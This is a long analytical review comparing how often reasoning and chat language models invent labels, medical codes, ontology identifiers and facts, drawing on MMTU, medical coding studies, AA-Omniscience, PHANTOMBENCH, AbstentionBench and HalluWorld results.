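DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4o by an average of about 0.09 on CPA and CEA. If the reasoning models in these pairs had similar leads on those two tasks, most pairs would be roughly tied on CTA. For a chat model to lead on CTA by as much as GPT-4o did, reasoning would have to help considerably more on CPA and CEA than it appeared to in the earlier scores. The leaderboard therefore makes a large CTA penalty for reasoning look unlikely in these pairs, but it is compatible with no benefit or a small penalty.

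For GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, the reasoning version's lead on KB mapping is only about half to three-fifths of its lead across all 25 MMTU tasks. This fits the idea that reasoning helps less with recall than with calculation or code. Qwen3-235B is an exception, with a lead of 6.3 points on KB mapping and almost none overall.

When the models compared are not matched, the choice of models can reverse the result. GPT-4o ranks 13th of the 26 entries overall but eighth on KB mapping, where its score of 0.498 beats those of several reasoning models with better overall scores, including DeepSeek-R1 (0.490) and Gemini-2.5-flash (0.472). Comparing only these models might suggest that reasoning hurts knowledge-base annotation, while comparing the reasoning model o4-mini (0.503) with the small chat model GPT-4o-mini (0.326) would suggest that it helps a lot.

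Model size seems to explain part of this. GPT-5 scores 0.612 on KB mapping, and GPT-5-mini scores 0.528. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, scores 0.423, and the 20-billion-parameter version scores 0.305. But Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B score almost the same with thinking on. Still, GPT-4o's lead over o4-mini on CTA could simply mean that a larger model had memorized more of DBpedia.

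All the leaderboard's entries date from 20 October 2025, so it has no scores for models released in the year since. It also has none for Anthropic's models.

### Two analyses of the errors

Xing and colleagues also sampled ten questions from each of the 25 tasks and sorted the errors by hand to see why models failed.

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Table understanding | 38% |
| Reasoning and coding | 28% |
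| Knowledge | 18% |
| Other | 15% |

The knowledge category combines invented references with false statements about real things, so the 18% figure, or about 45 errors out of 250, does not measure invention alone. Xing and colleagues name CTA, CEA, semantic joins (matching tables through related meanings) and filling in missing values as sources of these errors. Ten questions from each of those four tasks would make only 40, so at least a few of the errors must have come from other tasks.

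No more than ten of the sampled questions were about column types. If five of ten column-type errors were invented labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 81%. Xing and colleagues don't break the sample down by kind of model, so readers can't tell from it whether reasoning models invented more labels than chat models.

The table understanding category matters for CTA too, because a model with good knowledge of DBpedia can still misread a table. In one MMTU example, a model chose the right operation for reshaping a table but miscounted the columns and applied it to the fifth instead of the sixth. The same mistake in column typing could produce the label River for a column of lakes, which is a valid label but the wrong one.

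GPT-4o probably outscored o4-mini on CTA because it was better at knowing or choosing the type, not because it read the tables more accurately. When Xing and colleagues asked models to retrieve a single cell from a large table, o4-mini scored 0.884 and GPT-4o 0.441. The difference may be smaller on CTA, where the tables were much shorter, but there is no reason to expect it to favour GPT-4o.

In a second analysis, Xing and colleagues had a language model inspect each question and its correct answer, then classify the error. o4-mini classified about 3.3% of its own errors as hallucinated facts.

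This figure is weak evidence that invented labels are rare in CTA, because it covers all 25 tasks, and most of them offer little opportunity to invent a label. An average score of 0.66 on 28,136 questions implies roughly 9,500 errors. If the 3.3% share holds for all of them, a little over 300 were hallucinated facts. The later version of MMTU has 881 CTA questions, so o4-mini's invented-label rate on CTA could be anywhere from zero, if all the hallucinated facts came from other tasks, to about 36%, if every one was an invented type.

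The classifier could also miss inventions, because o4-mini would have to judge them from the same memory of DBpedia that produced them.

The two percentages are compatible, even though one is more than five times the other, because the hand-sorted category is broader and the hand-sorted sample weights small and large tasks equally.

Counting invented labels directly would be cheap. Running the 881 CTA questions would cost about $15 with GPT-5 and $4 with GPT-5-Chat, based on the average prices Xing and colleagues report for the whole benchmark. The evaluator would then only need to look up each answer in a suitable copy of DBpedia.

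### The questions that o4-mini removed

The first version of MMTU had 30,647 questions. Xing and colleagues had experts check the official answers and evaluation scripts on 20 questions per task, only 2% of the CTA questions. For the official release in October 2025, they cut the total to 28,136 with a quality filter that used o4-mini to identify the questions to remove.

The filter removed about 8% of all questions but about 12% of those on KB mapping. CTA went from 1,000 questions to 881, CPA to 873 and CEA to 892.

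MMTU also ranks o4-mini, so the filter could have favoured it. If o4-mini tended to reject questions whose official answers differed from its own, its score would rise more than other models' scores. The filter might also have favoured reasoning models generally, if they tend to make similar errors.

The scores before and after the filter show little sign of this. On the whole benchmark, o4-mini rose from 0.639 to 0.660 and GPT-4o from 0.491 to 0.507, a relative gain of 3.3% for each. On KB mapping, o4-mini gained about 9%, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each gained about 8%. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, going from 0.488 to 0.490. However, MMTU-Benchmark lists the R1-0528 release, which may not be the one that Xing and colleagues tested earlier.

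The same figures allow a rough estimate of how the models did on the 354 KB-mapping questions that the filter removed. GPT-4o had answered about 17% of them correctly, o4-mini about 16% and Llama-3.3-70B about 15%, compared with between 40% and 46% on the full set of 3,000. So the removed questions were much harder than average, had faulty official answers, or both. The reasoning model, o4-mini, scored about the same on them as the two chat models.

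This check covers the three tasks together, so it could miss a bias that affects only CTA. It also can't show whether the filter changed the number of invented labels. The filter should remove questions whose official answer is wrong, but o4-mini may also have rejected some whose answer was right if it didn't recognise an unusual class name, such as MeanOfTransportation. Models seem most likely to invent a type for these columns, so removing them would lower the invented-label rates of both reasoning and chat models.

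## Invented identifiers in medical coding, ontologies and entity linking

Language models invent official labels in other fields too. When models had to give medical codes from memory, between 2% and 45% of their answers were codes that did not exist. These counts show that the failure Xing and colleagues describe is common, but not whether reasoning makes it worse, because no one has published such counts for a reasoning model and its chat counterpart when both answer from memory.

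Most of the counts also concern numeric codes, while DBpedia's types have readable names. The two make different demands on a model.

### Numeric codes and readable names

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of the signs of disease, gives ataxia (poor coordination) the identifier HP:0001251. Nothing about ataxia suggests that number, so a model that didn't learn the pair from its training text has to guess seven digits.

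A name like Lake is easier, because a model that has never seen DBpedia's class list can often guess it correctly from the ordinary English word. Guessing this way also produces convincing errors such as FreshwaterLake, and reasoning could even lead a model to one.

Some codes are partly meaningful. In ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's disease classification, the first three characters give a category and later ones narrow it down. A model that has learned the category may still have to guess the remaining characters.

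### Medical billing codes

The standard early study is *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, by Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024). They gave four chat models from 2023, none of them a reasoning model, the official descriptions of 27,320 codes from a year of records at the Mount Sinai Health System. The models had to recall each code without a list to choose from. GPT-4 did best, giving the exact code for 46% of descriptions in ICD-9-CM (the older disease classification), 34% in ICD-10-CM and 50% in CPT, which covers procedures.

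Soroush and colleagues called a code fabricated if it was missing from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large collection of medical vocabularies. They reported fabricated codes as a share of wrong answers, so the invented-label rate across all answers is that share multiplied by the error rate. For GPT-4 on ICD-10-CM, this is 0.185 × 0.658, or about 12%.

| Invented codes as a share of all answers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
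|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (7,697 codes) | 2% | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| ICD-10-CM (15,950 codes) | 12% | 14% | 36% | 30% |
| CPT (3,673 codes) | 3% | 4% | 14% | 44% |

GPT-4 got more than half of the ICD-9-CM codes wrong but invented only 2% of them. Those codes have at most five digits, and many of the possible combinations are in use, so a wrong guess is often a real code. ICD-10-CM codes can have seven characters, which allows more combinations that aren't real codes. This probably explains much of the difference between the two rows.

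Llama 2 is the exception, as it invented fewer codes for ICD-10-CM than for ICD-9-CM. It often gave short, vague codes, and about 35% of its wrong ICD-10-CM answers were real codes too broad for billing.

When GPT-4 got an ICD-10-CM code wrong, the first three characters, which give the category, were usually right, and the error most often began at the fourth. GPT-4 did much better on common codes. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 76% on 200 ICD-10-CM codes sampled according to how often the hospitals used them. That may help explain why *AI integration in nephrology* reports 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0 on ICD-10 codes for kidney disease, since codes from one specialty could mostly cover familiar diagnoses.

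### Clinical concepts in SNOMED CT

Newer models still invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a very large vocabulary of clinical concepts with numeric identifiers. The test set had 68 hospital discharge summaries with 24,087 annotated phrases. When the models had to recall identifiers from memory (open recall), between 11% and 19% of the identifiers they gave did not exist in the March 2025 US release.

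Born and colleagues also report that roughly 20% to 55% of the *distinct* identifiers were invented. This range is much higher because it counts a real code once even if a model uses it a thousand times, and most invented codes appeared only once. The lower range, which is the share of answers, is the one comparable to the invented-label rate used here.

In one version of the test, the models received the exact phrases to label, so all their answers can be split into three groups.

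| Model | Invented | Existing but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Opus invented codes at almost the same rate, but their accuracy differs by more than 15 percentage points. Sonnet invented the most codes but was still more accurate than GPT-5.2. Inferring invention rates from accuracy, as readers of the MMTU scores have to, would rank these models wrongly.

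The accuracy figures warrant some caution because Born and most of the other researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to re-annotate the test set. The re-annotation affects which existing codes count as correct, but not the first column, which depends only on whether a code is in SNOMED CT.

Every SNOMED CT identifier ends in a check digit, calculated from the digits before it, that lets software catch typing errors. Between 96% and 99% of the distinct invented identifiers were malformed, nearly always because that digit was wrong. If the models had picked the last digit at random, about 10% would have passed the check. Fewer did, perhaps because made-up numbers that pass often belong to a real concept. If so, the lookup would count them as existing but wrong, and the invented-label rate would understate how often the models were guessing.

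Some of GPT-5.2's bad codes came from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it gave 787-2, which is the correct LOINC code but not a SNOMED CT identifier. Answering LakeBodyOfWater when the task calls for a DBpedia class is the same kind of error. About 4% of the distinct codes were real SNOMED CT identifiers that the vocabulary's editors had retired, and Born and colleagues counted these separately from the invented ones.

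### Biomedical ontologies and Wikidata

Tests on two ontologies provide good evidence that numeric identifiers require rote memory. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, gave two chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the names of 18,988 HPO terms and asked for the identifiers. They did the same with 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing genes and proteins. The prompt listed no identifiers.

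| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology (cell parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average mentions of a term's name in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average mentions of its identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |

In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, HPO's names appear far more often than the Gene Ontology's, but its identifiers appear far less often, and the models recalled them only about half as well. Familiarity with a term evidently doesn't help much if papers rarely include its identifier. For terms that no one had used to annotate a disease or protein, the models got only 0.3% of identifiers right in HPO and 0.4% in the Gene Ontology.

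Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a concept was in hospital notes and how often models invented a code for it. This is compatible with Hier and colleagues' result because doctors' notes contain the names of conditions but not their SNOMED CT numbers, so a concept can be common in notes while its identifier is rare in training text. Born and colleagues also counted invented codes, while Hier and colleagues counted all errors together.

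Because of that, GPT-4o's invented-label rate on HPO could be anywhere from zero to 91%. It would be unwise to assume the high end, because a guessed identifier can turn out to be real. About 6,500 HPO terms, or 34% of the total, have seven-digit identifiers that begin with 000. Only 10,000 numbers fit that pattern, so a random guess among them has roughly a two-in-three chance of matching a real term. A random guess among all ten million seven-digit numbers would almost never match, since HPO has fewer than 19,000 terms.

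In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri et al. (2024) counted the identifiers that models invented for the Gene Ontology, ICD-10, Wikidata and Uberon, an anatomy ontology. They report the share of distinct identifiers that were invented and the share of wrong answers that were due to invention. They tested Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of which is a reasoning model.

Entity linking attaches names in text to entries in a knowledge base. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which less than 1% of the Wikidata identifiers (QIDs) from GPT-3.5 were correct. The researchers concluded that models "tended to fictionalize QIDs" and asked for Wikipedia page titles instead. Some of the wrong QIDs may have belonged to real but unrelated items. Precision counts both kinds as errors, so it doesn't show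 how many were invented.

An earlier study similarly found that a model could know a medical term without knowing its code. Hier, Obafemi-Ajayi and Munzir (2024), in *High-Throughput Phenotyping of Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 identified and categorised the signs of disease in clinical summaries well but had trouble retrieving the correct HPO identifiers.

### Readable names

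There is much less evidence on invented names. The MMTU claim needs a count of the type names a model invents when it must recall a fixed list from memory, but nobody seems to have published one.

*MAKIEval* (2025) comes closest to measuring how often models invent names. It extracts the names of cultural items, such as books and clothing, from text that models wrote in several languages, and searches for each name in Wikidata. On average, about 26% to 36% of the names had no match, depending on the topic, and a manual review of those names found clear signs of hallucination. But the models were writing free text rather than annotating, and some unmatched names could belong to real things that Wikidata lacks or the search missed.

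In ontology matching, the usual error categories have no place for invented names. Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *OAEI-LLM*, designed a dataset that compares language models' matches with the expert answers of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, a long-running competition. It sorts the discrepancies into three groups:

- "missing from LLM", where the model overlooked an expert match
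- "missing from OAEI", where the model proposed a match for entries that have none in the expert answers
- "incorrect", where the model paired an entry with the wrong counterpart

The third group has the same four subtypes as the later OAEI-LLM-T dataset, none of which is for a counterpart that doesn't exist. An invented name would usually fall under "incorrect". But if the expert answers had no match for the original entry, the invented name would fall under "missing from OAEI", as if the experts might have overlooked it.

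One example in the dataset shows how easily this could happen. Llama-3-8B matched Chair, in an ontology about research conferences, with ConferenceChair instead of Chairman. An ontology about conferences might well contain ConferenceChair, and the only way to tell whether this one does is to look it up. The dataset records the match as "disputed", meaning a relevant counterpart that differs from the experts' choice.

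Term typing is closer to column typing, since the model assigns a type to a term, but the best-documented results come from prompts that list the labels. *DREAM-LLMs at LLMs4OL 2025 Task B* (Wiangnak, Prabhong and colleagues, 2025) describes work for LLMs4OL 2025, a competition on building ontologies with language models. The prompts gave four models five examples and every type that appeared in the training data.

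| F1 score | Types listed | Test terms | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical investigations | 46 | 87 | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.793 | 0.770 |
| Materials science | 49 | 37 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.474 | 0.460 |
| Earth and environmental science | 177 | 626 | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.375 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, beat the chat models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o on all three sets, but only the third set is large enough to draw much from the gaps. No two of the models form a matched pair, and Wiangnak and colleagues didn't count how many answers fell outside the list. In the one error they describe in detail, Gemini chose a valid but incorrect label, assigning "term imported" to the type "curation status specification" when the answer was "obsolescence reason specification".

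Fathallah, Das and colleagues write in *From GPT to Mistral* that language models building whole ontologies struggle to reuse existing ones and produce "hallucinated entities" as a result, but they give this as background, without a rate. Such errors are hard to count because someone building an ontology is supposed to create new classes. For example, a new class called FreshwaterLake would be a reasonable design choice, and it would count as an invented label only if the model presented it as a class that DBpedia already has.

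That ambiguity limits what we can learn from *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Ontology Generation*, by Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues. They asked two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek, to build ontologies that could answer 95 questions. Both models succeeded on about nine in ten, where success meant that a database query could extract the answer from the new ontology, whether the model had reused an existing term or made one up. The study had no chat model for comparison.

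### Reasoning and chat models on the same codes

*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison that includes both reasoning and chat models. It tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. For each expression, the prompt listed between 10 and 200 candidate codes that a search engine had retrieved from ICPC-2, a classification for primary care. The rate of nonexistent codes fell to nearly zero for most models, including large chat models, so there was little room for reasoning to raise or lower it.

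In the test's one matched pair, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at every length of candidate list. With 437 expressions, the margin of error for a difference is four or five points, so this is best read as a tie. Reasoning models used three to four times as many tokens per answer for at most a small gain.

Most of the remaining errors were poor choices or failures to abstain. In about 35% of the wrong selections, the expression was too vague to have a suitable code, but the model chose one anyway. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that can look codes up. The agents checked between 63,000 and 178,000 candidate codes per run and submitted fewer than 4% of them. Only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were correct, and the study attributes the wrong ones to errors of judgement.

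Reasoning may help with that judgement. In *Code Like Humans* (2025), a system for assigning ICD codes, a version that reasoned before choosing from a list consistently beat one that answered directly, even when the list contained many wrong codes. But the software restricted the direct version to codes on the list, so it could not invent any, and the result is about choosing among real codes.

Born and colleagues found the opposite in their SNOMED CT work. When they tried extended thinking while designing their prompts, it lowered accuracy and made results more variable, so they dropped it. They published no scores from those trials, so it is unclear whether the drop in accuracy came from more invented codes, worse choices among real ones, or both. Their final prompts still asked for a few words of reasoning before the answer.

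*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) comes closest to testing this question. It compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off on German tumour diagnoses. Thinking made responses more than a hundred times slower and did not improve exact accuracy. In some settings it slightly improved partial accuracy, which may be because the model could reason its way to the right category, indicated by a code's first characters, but had to recall the last characters from memory. The researchers noted that fewer malformed codes did not reliably mean more correct ones. But a code can be well formed and still not exist, so these results don't settle whether thinking made Qwen3 invent more codes or fewer.

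## Reasoning and chat models on factual recall and nonexistent things

Researchers have measured false statements of fact far more often than invented labels. The most relevant tests make a model answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. Some compare unrelated models, while others come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by comparing matched pairs of models or one model at several levels of reasoning effort. Despite these differences, people often cite the results as proof that reasoning makes models hallucinate more.

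### The OpenAI figures that started the debate

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, which is a developer's report on its own tests of a model. Two of the tests, PersonQA and SimpleQA, measured recall. PersonQA consists of questions about publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has more than 4,000 short factual questions.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
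|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor o1. All three models in the table are reasoning models, so the table can't show how reasoning models compare with chat models, although news coverage took the result as a sign that better reasoning brings more hallucination.

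OpenAI said that o4-mini did worse because smaller models have less knowledge, and that o3 made more claims than o1, both true and false. The PersonQA figures fit that account. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. Of the questions it failed to get right, o1 answered 30% wrongly (0.16 / 0.53) and o3 80% (0.33 / 0.41). So o3 got more questions right than o1, but was much less likely to abstain on the rest. The same calculation gives 75% for o4-mini, slightly better than o3, although its published hallucination rate is worse.

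DeepSeek had already reported a contrasting result from a matched pair in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model, R1, answered 30.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and the chat model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 24.9%. That gap is too large to be chance on a test of this size. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, R1 scored lower than V3 (63.7% versus 68.0%), which DeepSeek attributed mainly to R1's refusal to answer some questions after safety training. These accuracy scores don't show how often either model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

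### AA-Omniscience and the models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most current measurements of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The answers are short and exact, for example the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

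Models get no tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can't fully answer. The share of all its replies that are wrong equals the rate multiplied by one minus the accuracy. The table below includes this share because it is closer in form to the invented-label rate, which also divides by all answers. This share and some of the other entries are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate.

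| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | Late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The two versions are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the October 2026 version has 3,000 questions, and the company removed questions that had become too easy. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. But of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to roughly 70%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.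 Both models were reasoning at high or maximum effort.

Hallucination rates can also differ widely between two reasoning models from the same developer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so Astra did not improve simply by declining questions it could have answered.

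Reasoning and non-reasoning models have each had the lowest rate at some point in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis listed a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 first, at 17%. By September the leader was MiniCPM5-1B, running without reasoning, at 1%. The current leader is Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, at 4%. MiniCPM5-1B is too small to know many of the answers, and a model that declined every question would score 0%, so its 1% mostly means that it declined to guess.

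AA-Omniscience is a good guide to which model to trust with factual questions. Its rankings compare unrelated models, so they do not show whether reasoning raises hallucination, only that reasoning models can have very high or very low hallucination rates.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) studied a problem closer to that of invented labels. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, they asked models about 62,411 things that do not exist and counted any reply that treated the thing as real as a hallucination.

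They made the names by recombining parts of real ones. For technical terms, they blended words and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they joined a common pattern to a more distinctive phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name that appeared in it.

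FreshwaterLake has the same kind of structure. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, models hallucinated somewhat more on names that looked more plausible, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

The questions come in four main types:

- Existence: "Does the term 'X' actually exist?"
- Meaning: "What does 'X' mean?"
- Date: "When was 'X' first introduced?"
- Place: "Where was 'X' discovered?"

All the questions except the existence question imply that the thing is real. Jung and Gonen also asked about the origin, uses and relatives of some terms, and models hallucinated more on these questions than on those about dates and places. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

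The next table gives hallucination rates on a subset of 1,060 terms. The first row averages six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small open models, average | 16% | 36% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
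| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort (reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. Their reasoning group is DeepSeek-R1 32B (a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's chains of thought) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Both have hallucination rates well above the average of the six small models on every question type except existence. But Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, has the worst rates in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Jung and Gonen list under proprietary models, is a reasoning model and has much lower rates than the two in their reasoning group.

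Size could explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-OSS-20B are both larger than the six models in the average, and the largest models in two families hallucinated more than smaller ones. When asked for the locations of nonexistent events and other entities, Qwen 3 14B hallucinated 16% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 43% of the time.

Qwen 3 32B is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek-R1 32B because the two have the same size and related origins. DeepSeek-R1 still hallucinates far more about terms, but the gap is smaller on the places of entities, with 64% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for Qwen 3. The match is imperfect because DeepSeek built its model on the earlier Qwen 2.5. Testing Qwen 3 with thinking on and off would have given a much better comparison, but Jung and Gonen report only one set of scores for each size.

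The pattern is different for questions about whether something exists. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted only 4% of the invented terms as real, but it hallucinated on 73% of the questions about where the terms came from. It could evidently recognise most of the names as unfamiliar when asked whether they were real, but often didn't when the question assumed they were. The better performance on existence questions is less clear for DeepSeek-R1 32B, which wrongly accepted 9% of invented terms and 15% of invented entities, about twice the rates of Qwen 3 32B.

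A low hallucination rate can also come from general caution. The small models that most often abstained on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more often on real ones. A model can also abstain and still invent details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or nonexistent details in 17% of them, usually about something related. For example, Qwen 3 8B said the "Delta Air train crash" was not a well-documented event, then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

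### Matched pairs and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. Its 20 datasets include questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. For example, a model can't answer "How deep is the lake?" without knowing which lake is meant.

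Kirichenko and colleagues compared existing models with versions further trained on long chains of thought. On average, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24%, even on mathematics and science questions. Jung and Gonen cite this finding as consistent with their own results. Kirichenko and colleagues' study is stronger evidence about reasoning than the *PHANTOMBENCH* averages because it compares related models, but it can't separate the effect of the chain of thought from that of the extra training.

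To isolate the chain of thought, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It sorted the questions by whether the model was right in each mode. The effect of thinking on accuracy is then:

change in accuracy = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

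A corrected question is one that the model got wrong without thinking and right with it, and a spoiled question is the reverse. Both kinds occurred, and there were too many spoiled questions to ignore. So thinking can replace some correct answers with wrong ones even when it raises a model's overall score.

Surveys disagree about how much such results show. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) describes "growing evidence" that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that this is disputed for models with a complete training pipeline; work by Yao and colleagues suggests it may not hold for them. Yu, Li and colleagues applied a stricter standard in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (October 2026). Among 58 sources they reviewed, they found no comparison establishing that a specific change improved reasoning and made a model less factually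 reliable under matched conditions.

The two conclusions are compatible. Many of the reasoning models tested hallucinate more than the chat models they were compared with, but no study in that review had ruled out other differences between the models as the cause. *AbstentionBench* comes close to doing so, but it measures whether models decline unanswerable questions, and a model could get worse at that without becoming less accurate on answerable ones.

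### One model at several effort levels

Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on all four types of question. This is evidence against the idea that thinking itself causes hallucination, since more thinking should then have made the model worse. Jung and Gonen suggest that extra thinking may help a model retrieve what it knows, an idea from *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by Gekhman and colleagues.

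But at medium effort GPT-OSS-20B often hit the length limit before answering, and the published rates exclude those replies. The last column below shows the lowest and highest rates it could have had on the 1,060 terms if it had finished every reply. The lowest assumes that all the unfinished replies would have been abstentions, and the highest assumes that all would have been hallucinations.

| Question | Low effort, rate | Medium effort, finished replies | Medium effort, rate among finished | Medium effort, possible range |
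|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4% | 98% | 2% | 2–4% |
| Meaning | 55% | 80% | 41% | 33–53% |
| Date | 55% | 51% | 31% | 16–65% |
| Place | 73% | 25% | 44% | 11–86% |

The whole range falls below the low-effort rate only for questions about meaning, and by a small margin. For questions about place, three-quarters of the replies never finished, so the apparent drop from 73% to 44% could be real, or GPT-OSS-20B could have run out of space on the terms it was most likely to hallucinate about. The results for entities are inconclusive on all four question types. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B finished so few replies that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

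These results do weaken the idea that hallucination rises steadily with effort.

The GPT-5 results add a little more evidence on reasoning effort. Jackson and colleagues classed the model as knowledgeable but unreliable at minimal effort, and at high effort its hallucination rate was still 81%. A longer chain of thought was evidently not enough to make it abstain when it should have.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) includes the fullest test of effort levels, but it uses a different kind of question. In its main setting, a model reads a description of a small grid of rooms and objects, then answers questions about what is there or what will happen next. A program that tracks the grid supplies the correct answers.

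| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Maximum | – | 8.1% |

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate barely changes with more thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rises slightly when thinking is turned on, but more thinking beyond that makes little difference. Most of the increase comes from questions about cause and effect, such as which squares a flood will cover. On those, its rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at maximum effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to hallucinate intermediate steps that don't happen.

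In the other two settings, thinking mostly helped. On questions about chess positions, it cut GPT-5.5's hallucination rate from 48.3% to 0.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 39.7% to 19.8%. On questions about long records of computer commands, Sonnet's rate fell from 20.8% without thinking to 13.8% at maximum effort. The benefit may be overstated, because models without thinking had only 256 tokens for the whole reply, while thinking models had about 16,000 more.

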